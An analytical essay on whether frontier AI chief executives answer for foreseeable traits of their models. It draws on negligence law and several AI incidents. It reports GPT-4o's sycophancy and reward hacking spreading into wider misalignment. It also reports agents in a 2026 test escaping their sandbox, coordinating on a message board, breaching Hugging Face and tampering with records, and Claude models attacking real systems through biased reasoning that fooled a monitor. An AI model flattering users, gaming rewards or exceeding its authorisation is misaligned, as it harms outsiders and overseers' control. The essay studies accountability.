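# The responsibility of frontier AI chief executives for foreseeable characteristics of their systems

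## What does it mean to hold a chief executive answerable for an AI system?

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The chief executive is the person who runs such a company day to day, whatever their title, including a founder who does that job. Chief executives make or delegate the decisions about what to train, how to test it and when to release it, and those decisions affect how the models behave. The debate over their responsibility is about when they must answer personally for that behaviour, alongside or instead of the company, its engineers and its users. It draws on moral philosophy, negligence law and technical facts about training.

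In a hypothetical case, a company tunes its chatbot on user approval, so that answers people rate highly become more common. Before launch, several employees warn the chief executive that the new version flatters people. The chief executive reads the warning, looks at the excellent user ratings and approves the launch. A few weeks later, a woman tells the chatbot that she plans to stop taking her heart medication because she feels fine. The chatbot praises her for trusting her body. She stops taking it and ends up in hospital.

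Something like the first half of this happened in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because trial users liked it. It began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout and later called the launch the wrong decision. The real case is less clear than the invented one, because the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch, without naming anyone.

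### Four senses of responsibility

Whether the invented chief executive is "responsible" for the woman's injury depends on the sense of the word. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classification by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart and distinguishes causal, role, legal and moral responsibility.

Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. A person need only be a cause of the outcome, not the only cause or the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the person's act was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome but no longer do so if the act is removed. Here the set might contain the tuning on user ratings, the launch, the woman's message and her decision to follow the reply. Without the launch, the remaining conditions don't guarantee the injury, so the chief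 executive's approval was a cause. The engineers' choice of user ratings and the woman's own decision were also causes.

A simpler test, whether the harm would have happened without the act, fails because a person can be responsible for a harm that would have happened anyway. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) describes two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same instant. Neither could have prevented the death by holding fire, yet each is plainly responsible for it. The same is true of two executives who each have the power to order a launch and who both order it.

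Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a job. A chief executive's job includes deciding on major launches or making sure that someone competent does. Roles can be unfair, and Porter and colleagues list what a fair one requires, including that the person can do it and that it does not conflict with their other duties. Their example of a bad role is that of an engineer whose orders to deliver on time conflict with the duty to make the product safe. Chief executives have a role of their own and also set the terms of everyone else's.

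Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can make a person pay money or stop what they are doing, or can punish them. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm) and breached it, and that the breach caused the kind of harm the duty exists to prevent. Whether that duty falls on a chief executive or only on the company is a further legal question.

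Moral responsibility concerns whether it is fair to trace an outcome to a person's own choices. Someone can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect; it is doubtful that they deserve blame. Porter and colleagues also distinguish moral responsibility from blameworthiness. On their account, a person who voluntarily caused harm they could reasonably have foreseen owes an explanation, but is blameworthy only if they also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that others could expect.

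That leaves room for answerability, the main concern in what follows. A chief executive is answerable for a decision when others may properly ask them to explain and justify it, whether or not blame or a penalty follows. In *Answering for Crime*, Duff (2007) bases his account of criminal law on the distinction between answering for something and being liable for it, and stresses that people answer *to* those with the standing to call them to account. The injured woman has that standing on any view, and the company's board and a regulator plausibly do. A rival chief executive who shipped the same flaw without regret may not, at least if some philosophers are right that hypocrites lack the standing to blame.

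A chief executive's explanation can be good enough to settle a complaint. Suppose the chief executive had delayed the launch, paid for a proper study of the flattery problem and received convincing evidence that a fix worked, and that the fix later failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The woman would still be entitled to ask what happened, but she would have much less reason to blame anyone.

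Blame and liability concern what has already gone wrong, while role responsibility is mostly forward-looking. Once the chief executive learns of the injury, the job requires finding out how many other users received similar advice and correcting the product, even if the original launch was defensible. Philosophers also use "forward-looking" for a different idea, that blame is justified by its good effects on future conduct. Calls to make an example of an executive rest on this kind of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard objection that such reasoning could, in exceptional cases, justify blaming people known to be innocent.

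### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge condition requires that they were sufficiently aware of what they were doing, including its likely consequences. The invented chief executive seems to meet both, since they had the power to delay the launch and had read the warning. Control would be in doubt if the board had ordered the launch over the chief executive's objection, and knowledge would be in doubt if a manager had hidden the warning. However, most philosophers hold that ignorance is no excuse when the person is to blame for it.

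Some researchers have made the knowledge condition mathematical. Write Pr for the probabilities that the person believed at the time, *a* for what they did and *a′* for an alternative. On the version that Beckers attributes to Braham and van Hees, the condition holds if, for some alternative,

Pr(*a* causes the harm) > Pr(*a′* causes the harm).

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner look at the probability that the harm happens at all, rather than the probability that a particular person causes it. The two approaches disagree about a chief executive who believes that a rival is about to offer the same users an equally flattering chatbot. Holding back would make the executive less likely to cause the harm, but the harm would be just as likely to happen. Beckers combines the approaches by saying that a person should first minimise the probability of the harm and then, if possible, the probability of causing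 it. On that view, "someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse, because the executive could have avoided causing the harm without leaving users worse off.

Neither condition refers to companies. Porter and colleagues treat institutions as capable of moral responsibility, though they think this capacity ultimately reduces to the agency of the people inside them. When it is unclear who in a company made a decision, they suggest initially attributing it to the company. That is a sensible start, but it does not settle whether an individual is also responsible. A company can be responsible for a launch that happened before its current chief executive arrived, or one that subordinates pushed through by hiding test results, without the chief executive automatically being responsible too. But a chief executive who read the warning and approved the launch made their own choice, which compensation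 from the company's funds would not explain.

In practice blame often lands in the wrong place. After an Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one to bear criminal liability; prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent. Their objection is that she alone carried the criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. The same mistake is possible in the other direction, since a famous chief executive is an easy target for anger about decisions that dozens of other people made. (Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of many hands.)

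### How developers make a frontier model

Applying these conditions of control and knowledge requires understanding how AI systems are developed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six overlapping stages. Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been tuned for a particular use.

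Post-training shapes much of the model's manner. As OpenAI describes it, developers first train the base model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, reward signals score the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it, and their relative weight shapes the model's behaviour. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

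Developers evaluate the model next, although they typically alternate between testing and further training. OpenAI's checks at the time included standard test sets, hands-on use by experts, safety tests and trials with a small share of users. Only some of these could block a launch; tests for deception and hallucination (fabricated information), for instance, were mostly used to track progress. Someone in the company has to decide which results can block a release, and that decision matters as much as the tests.

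People use AI models through systems built around them. ChatGPT, for example, combines models such as GPT-5 with a chat interface, web access, content processing and other components. These systems can change after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. When the April update went wrong, OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, revising the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

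The two remedies act on different parts of the problem. A model's *training environment* is the data, tasks, reward signals and test settings that shape and measure its behaviour before release. Its *deployment environment* is the product around it once it is in use, along with its instructions and permissions, the safeguards, the users and the business incentives. Either can produce or worsen a *system characteristic*, which is a stable tendency of a model or product rather than a single output. The chatbot's reply about the heart medication was a single output, whereas the staff had warned about a characteristic, its habit of flattering people.

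### What counts as foreseeable

No chief executive could have predicted the exact words the woman received, but negligence law has long dealt with this sort of problem. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1983, a drunk driver veered off a boulevard and hit a telephone booth 15 feet from the kerb. Charles Bigbee, who was inside, saw the car coming but could not get out because the door jammed. The companies behind the booth argued that the risk was unforeseeable. The court held that a jury could find otherwise, particularly as a car had struck a booth at the same spot 20 months earlier. Only the general character of the harm must be foreseeable, and the harm need not be more likely than not. It is enough that a reasonably thoughtful person would take the risk into account. The court sent the case back for trial without finding the companies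 negligent.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended during a tea break, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, the vapour exploded, and he was severely burned. The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected his claim, but the House of Lords allowed his appeal. Lord Reid reasoned that burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that it was no defence that a known source of danger had behaved unpredictably. The Post Office would have escaped liability only if the damage had been of a different *kind*.

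Foreseeability then depends greatly on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. One of the Scottish judges had thought an explosion different in kind from the foreseeable dangers, while Lord Jenkins found the distinction between burning and exploding too fine. Philosophers are similarly divided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require the person to have had the specific harm in mind, while others think it enough to have believed that someone might come to harm. In the chatbot case, "this patient stops this drug" is too narrow for anyone to have foreseen, and "something bad happens to a user" is so broad that almost any harm would be foreseeable. "Users act on flattering replies about their health and get hurt" seems about right, and a chief executive who had read the staff's warning could have expected that. So a harm is *foreseeable* here if a reasonable person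 in the chief executive's position, with the information available to them, would have expected that kind of harm as a real possibility.

Foreseeing a risk does not always create a duty to remove it. Justice Kroninger, dissenting in part in *Bigbee*, argued that almost everything people do carries some conceivable danger, and that the law should weigh that danger against the activity's usefulness. He would have rejected the claim about the booth's location, partly because he saw no reason to think the companies could foresee the crash better than anyone else. A chief executive whose company holds its own unpublished test results would find that argument much harder to make.

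### Four grounds for developmental responsibility

"Developmental responsibility" here means being answerable for traits that a system acquires from conditions its makers set. It is not an established legal term, nor is it one of the senses of responsibility that Porter and colleagues distinguish. It covers a system's tendency to flatter if the company's training or product choices produced that tendency. It leaves open whether anyone deserves blame or owes damages.

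There are four main grounds for holding a chief executive responsible for an AI system's characteristics. The first is causal control, the power to bring about, change or prevent a characteristic through one's decisions. The second is epistemic access, the ability to learn facts about the system, including internal test results that outsiders cannot see. The third is benefit, since a chief executive may gain from selling the system through shares, pay or prestige. The fourth is influence, since a prominent chief executive may affect what the rest of the industry treats as normal. Control and access correspond fairly directly to the two standard conditions for moral responsibility. Benefit and influence do not, so anyone who relies on them needs a further argument for why they should count.

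## Which characteristics come from training and deployment conditions, and can they be foreseen?

A chief executive has causal control over a model's habits only if the company's choices produce them, and epistemic access to them only if there are signs to find in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers have described four cases from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to check whether these conditions held. The companies supplied most of the evidence about their own conduct and decided how much of it to publish, so their accounts call for some caution.

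### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's early assessment was that changes to GPT-4o which had each looked beneficial may together have made the model more sycophantic. The changes were meant to help it make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI usually tested adjustments independently and then combined them into one model.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose a developer scores answers on quality and on user approval. An honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a share *u* of the total weight, the scores are:

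honest answer: 0.8(1 − *u*) + 0.4*u*

flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *u*) + 0.9*u*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *u* passes 2/7, or about 29%. If *u* starts at zero and three separate changes each add ten percentage points, the honest answer still scores higher after any one or two of them, but the flattering answer scores higher after all three. Reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common. A real model has many more signals, and OpenAI hasn't published their weights, but testing each change separately can miss a combined effect in the same way.

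User ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to reward agreement, and they rate an answer before seeing its consequences. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

The release checks had a similar weakness. The user trial measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model should do well on all three. The standard test sets were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release tracked it. The expert testers were less subject to the bias toward flattery, but they gave only informal impressions, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

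OpenAI knew about the general risk. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

Besides flattering users excessively, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The product had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle and had not announced it proactively. Afterwards it committed to adding sycophancy tests and to treating behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch, even when user trials look good. The quick rollback is good evidence that OpenAI could control this behaviour.

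### Reward hacking that spreads

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophancy partly as exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators". On that description, sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grading, in this case people's preference for being agreed with.

Automatic graders have flaws too. Developers often train models on mathematics and programming by rewarding any answer that a checking program accepts, so a model can earn the reward by fooling the checker without solving the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade ago that was playing a boat-racing game and learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

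In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a paper on how cheating learned in training can spread into wider misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended). For example, a model might learn to fool a grader on coding tasks and then behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. Because cheating can spread this way, developers may not be able to contain it by fixing each flaw as they find it.

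Other researchers have since reproduced the effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) introduces a simple, openly available training environment that induces reward hacking, along with separate tests for misalignment. Its results average four or five training runs per condition. Without precautions, learning to cheat made the models more misaligned. Training on more robust tasks reduced the effect, as did a remedy called inoculation prompting.

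Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it is less likely to start misbehaving elsewhere. The usual explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions also learns to disregard instructions, and giving it permission avoids this. The researchers also tried to get the same protection by training models on artificial documents written to instil a belief. Behavioural tests suggested that the models had adopted the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. Inoculation prompting continued to work on these models.

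This matters for causal control because the developer chooses both the tasks and the instructions. A few words in a training prompt can affect how a model behaves in unrelated situations. The effect has been replicated, so it is probably not peculiar to Anthropic's training, but a simple research environment cannot show how often it occurs in commercial models.

The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, partly because current models can reason about their own evaluation. OpenAI's agents did this in the summer of 2026, with much more serious results.

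### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that OpenAI had intended to be sealed, with some of the usual safeguards off so that the tests would reveal their full abilities. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. The problem began during training two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

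| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent receives a task that it cannot complete without the internet, which OpenAI has blocked. It tries to get around the block and fails. |
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service. Others find it and add their own, creating a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet. Around this time, an OpenAI team notices some message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
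| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cybersecurity test. On-call responders advise that the test does not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity makes the shared service crash. OpenAI investigates and takes it offline. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents regain internet access and build a new message board. |
| 10–13 July | Agents find exposed login credentials and use them to get into Hugging Face's systems. |
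| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the breach. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement. |

Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

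Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the missed signals. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. OpenAI likewise maintains that the message board's importance was not apparent to the leaders handling the July outage.

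OpenAI identified four patterns behind the agents' behaviour, and each has some connection to conditions that the company set.

Agents cheated in one of the training runs that produced the research model. They increasingly searched for hidden files or grading code and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a flaw in the task, copied the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that such rewards "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That caution seems fair because nobody has retrained the model without them.

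The agents also persisted with tasks that looked impossible. The main cybersecurity test contained 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The technical report describes the combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents as rare and unexpected. That may be true of the combination, but OpenAI's earlier results showed that its models were failing on more than a fifth of the test.

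The messages between agents are harder to trace to a decision. OpenAI trains some models to work together on shared tasks, and it believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Agents also adopted goals from each other. One agent paused when it recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, though others refused to take part.

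Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but some had read online that the test also checked *how* an agent found its answer. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy this check, which did not exist in OpenAI's version, and their scores did not improve. A developer's reward signals shape a model's behaviour, but the model may act on a mistaken idea of what earns a reward.

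OpenAI had protections that it did not use in these tests. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out as they work) would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But that estimate is for the monitoring in place by late August, which may have been better than the monitoring available in July.

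### Bad security or bad training?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, examined the incident in September. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no human directed the agents' individual steps. The UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), names three conditions that came together in the incident: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

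The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel adds, in passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, that improving such an agent's planning can worsen the problem, because the agent will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

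Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that emphasis and argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. If a company gives agents a fixed goal, takes away legitimate ways of reaching it and barely enforces any rules, it should expect harmful shortcuts. They think talk of misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model, and that ordinary legal liability would be a better response than more technical research.

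They are right that OpenAI created the conditions, but "exactly what it was built to do" overstates the case. The technical report describes agents communicating across separate tests and tampering with records of how they had obtained their answers, and OpenAI did not design them to do either. The panel also says much of what its critics want it to say, since a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote attributes the agents' conduct to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The dispute therefore makes less difference to answerability than it might seem, because OpenAI chose both the training that may have encouraged cheating and the security arrangements that failed to contain it.

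The causes are less certain. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* points out that METR's review was meant to answer specific questions rather than establish the root cause. The training-based explanation therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own analysis.

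### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises in breaking into a fictional company's computers. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

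Anthropic initially considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of a simulation, as their instructions implied.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident, which involved the model Claude Mythos 5, and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the target was real. The model generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

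Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which a model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. Anthropic had seen milder versions of both problems in earlier models, and it describes the incidents as more severe examples of known failures rather than a new kind of misalignment.

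### Three grades of foreseeability

These cases were not equally foreseeable. It helps to sort a characteristic into one of three grades, according to what a reasonable person in the decision-maker's position could have learned by the date of the decision:

- **A documented trait.** Someone has already observed it in an earlier model, or in an earlier version of the same one. A developer should expect it and test for it.
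- **A new form of a known failure.** The type of problem is familiar, but its setting, scale or severity is new. A developer can foresee the kind of harm and take precautions that do not depend on knowing the details.
- **An undescribed trait.** Nobody has reported or predicted anything of the kind. General caution is about all that a developer can offer.

The sycophancy in the April 2025 update was a documented trait. OpenAI had discussed the risk in that model and had a written policy against it. The company could not easily have predicted how strongly the changes would interact, but it could have included a sycophancy test without predicting that. OpenAI says it had seen less use of the model for deeply personal advice a year earlier, so the danger to people seeking such advice was somewhat less obvious and looks more like a new form of a known problem.

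The spread of reward hacking into wider misbehaviour was at least partly foreseeable before November 2025, since it was at most a new form of a known failure. Developers already knew that models cheated and that models apply what they learn in training to new situations. Anthropic's study that month made the connection explicit. A developer who now lets a model earn reward by exploiting flawed tasks, without checking for wider effects, is taking a documented risk for which researchers have published at least one remedy.

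The Hugging Face incident moved up the scale as it unfolded. In early May, the agents' cheating was a documented trait, since OpenAI says all current frontier language models exhibit reward hacking. Their cooperation across separate runs was much less familiar. According to the technical report, the incident was the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, so the cooperation was perhaps the closest these cases came to an undescribed trait.

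Even so, people had anticipated something like it. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting", while OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported. Both can be right, because people can expect a kind of event before it first happens. As in the Edinburgh manhole case, whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. No one in May could have foreseen that agents would form a message board and break into Hugging Face, but people could have foreseen that agents would try to get around restrictions to pass a test.

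The UN panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July, shortly before the breach, warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (UN, 2026). According to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw, the panel also found that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions. These warnings could support the case for stronger containment, but they were too general to identify which of OpenAI's systems was weak.

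By 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its tests, the company had much more specific information. In May, its staff had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet. In late June, responders had linked suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. OpenAI therefore had documented evidence that this could happen again, even if the people who approved the restart had not connected the two incidents.

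Anthropic's incidents were a new form of a known failure. The company had already reported less severe cases of reckless behaviour and self-serving reasoning in its models. But it had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. The open internet connection was a more ordinary mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, could have revealed the mistake sooner.

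Publishing an incident makes similar ones easier for other developers to foresee. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified three incidents by the next. Before those disclosures, a developer might have thought an escape from a test environment fairly unlikely. A developer who runs the same kind of test today without checking internet access does so after two companies have published detailed accounts of what can go wrong.

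A company that investigates its models thoroughly also creates evidence that it should have foreseen their next failure, which gives companies a reason not to investigate. Judging companies by what they could have learned, as well as what they did learn, weakens that incentive.

### What remains hard to predict

Developers still cannot reliably predict how strong a trait will be in a particular model, and they cannot always identify which of their own choices produced it. Anthropic built a simulated version of its most serious incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement, but it could not find a single root cause of the original problem. Biased reasoning appeared during training but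 did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it.

Tests also don't fully predict what a model will do outside them. In that experiment, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show what they would do to a real target. Monitoring has a related weakness. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

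Users also add uncertainty, because they find uses for a product that its developer did not plan for. OpenAI concluded from the sycophancy episode that its tests would sometimes lag behind what it learned from real use. Anthropic has now added the kind of exercise its earlier testing lacked and expects that other gaps remain.

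## How much of training and release does a chief executive control?

The flattery and rule-breaking in the episodes of 2025 and 2026 can be traced to choices that companies made. But chief executives do not make all of their companies' choices, so it is harder to show that one person had causal control. Many of the decisions they do make affect the model only indirectly.

### Direct and structural control

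Chief executives have direct control over behavior they ask for, as when they tell engineers to make a chatbot flirt. They also have structural control over problems they may not want or even hear about, such as those testers miss when the launch date leaves them a week for testing.

The two kinds of control need different counterfactual tests. For a direct order, the test is whether the model would have behaved the same way if the chief executive had not given the order, or had given the opposite one. If the engineers were already building the feature, the order added little, but the chief executive might still have stopped it by refusing.

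A deadline works through other people, so its test has more steps. Suppose a model has a flaw. Let *d*₀ be the chance that testers find it in the time they have, *d*₁ the chance that they find it on a longer schedule, and *f* the chance that the company fixes the flaw or delays the launch once it knows. The longer schedule then reduces the chance of releasing the flaw by:

(*d*₁ − *d*₀) × *f*

With invented figures of 20% for *d*₀, 70% for *d*₁ and 80% for *f*, the reduction is 40 percentage points. But if no test checks for the flaw, *d*₁ equals *d*₀ and the deadline made no difference to that flaw. The chief executive also influences *f*, because staff who expect a launch anyway have less reason to insist on a fix.

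These tests measure a chief executive's control but don't settle their responsibility. A person can share responsibility for a harm that would have happened without them, as in the case of the two snipers.

### Goals, computing power and staff

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. A chief executive makes few of these decisions personally but sets the priorities for the people who make the rest.

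Those priorities can conflict. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that developers must balance keeping a model within its limits against the risk of making it "lazy", or too ready to give up when it meets an obstacle. A chief executive who asks for agents that finish long jobs without help is therefore pushing, knowingly or not, towards agents that carry on when they should stop. That gives the safety staff more to do, though it doesn't make the bad behaviour inevitable.

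The people at the top also largely decide whether those staff get the resources they need, and OpenAI's record on this is disputed. In 2023 the company promised its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges that the team's work received only 1–2% of the company's computing power. It also quotes a researcher who said that most of this was on the oldest cluster with the worst chips. The state relies on an article in *The New Yorker* for both claims.

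The two percentages may not measure the same thing. If OpenAI's total capacity had grown tenfold, 20% of the original capacity would be only 2% of the new total. Growth probably can't explain the whole gap, since OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it, and it wouldn't explain the old chips. When Jan Leike, who had led the team, left in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* records Altman's reply that "we have a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it. Altman was responding to Leike's general criticism, not to Florida's later figures.

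After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cites the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Few people in a company can approve this much extra computing or delay. If a company can find the computing power for monitoring after an incident, any earlier shortage was at least partly due to its priorities.

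Staffing is harder to judge from outside. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even an undisputed reorganisation would reveal little by itself, because the same people might do the same work under another name. Control depends on whether they still have the time and authority to delay training or release.

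### The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

Florida's most specific allegation about Altman's personal control concerns the launch of GPT-4o. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google planned to release an updated model that spring, and moved its own launch to the day before Google's. The Attorney General also alleges that the company replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation, and that when safety staff demanded more time, "Altman personally overruled them".

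OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had set. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A member of the preparedness team told the paper that one week had been enough to complete the evaluations, but that the timing was "squeezed" and this was not the best way to do them.

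OpenAI told the *Post* that it had not cut corners on safety, but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In response to Florida, an OpenAI spokesperson said in September 2026 that the company would work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. That statement does not address the events of May 2024.

The reporting therefore supports the claims that the evaluation was short and that leaders set the date, but gives much less support to the claim that Altman overruled the people who wanted more time. The state names no witness to that exchange in the complaint, and "leaders" could mean several people. If Altman did overrule them, he directly controlled the schedule. If he only approved a date that others had proposed, he played a smaller part, although he could presumably still have moved it.

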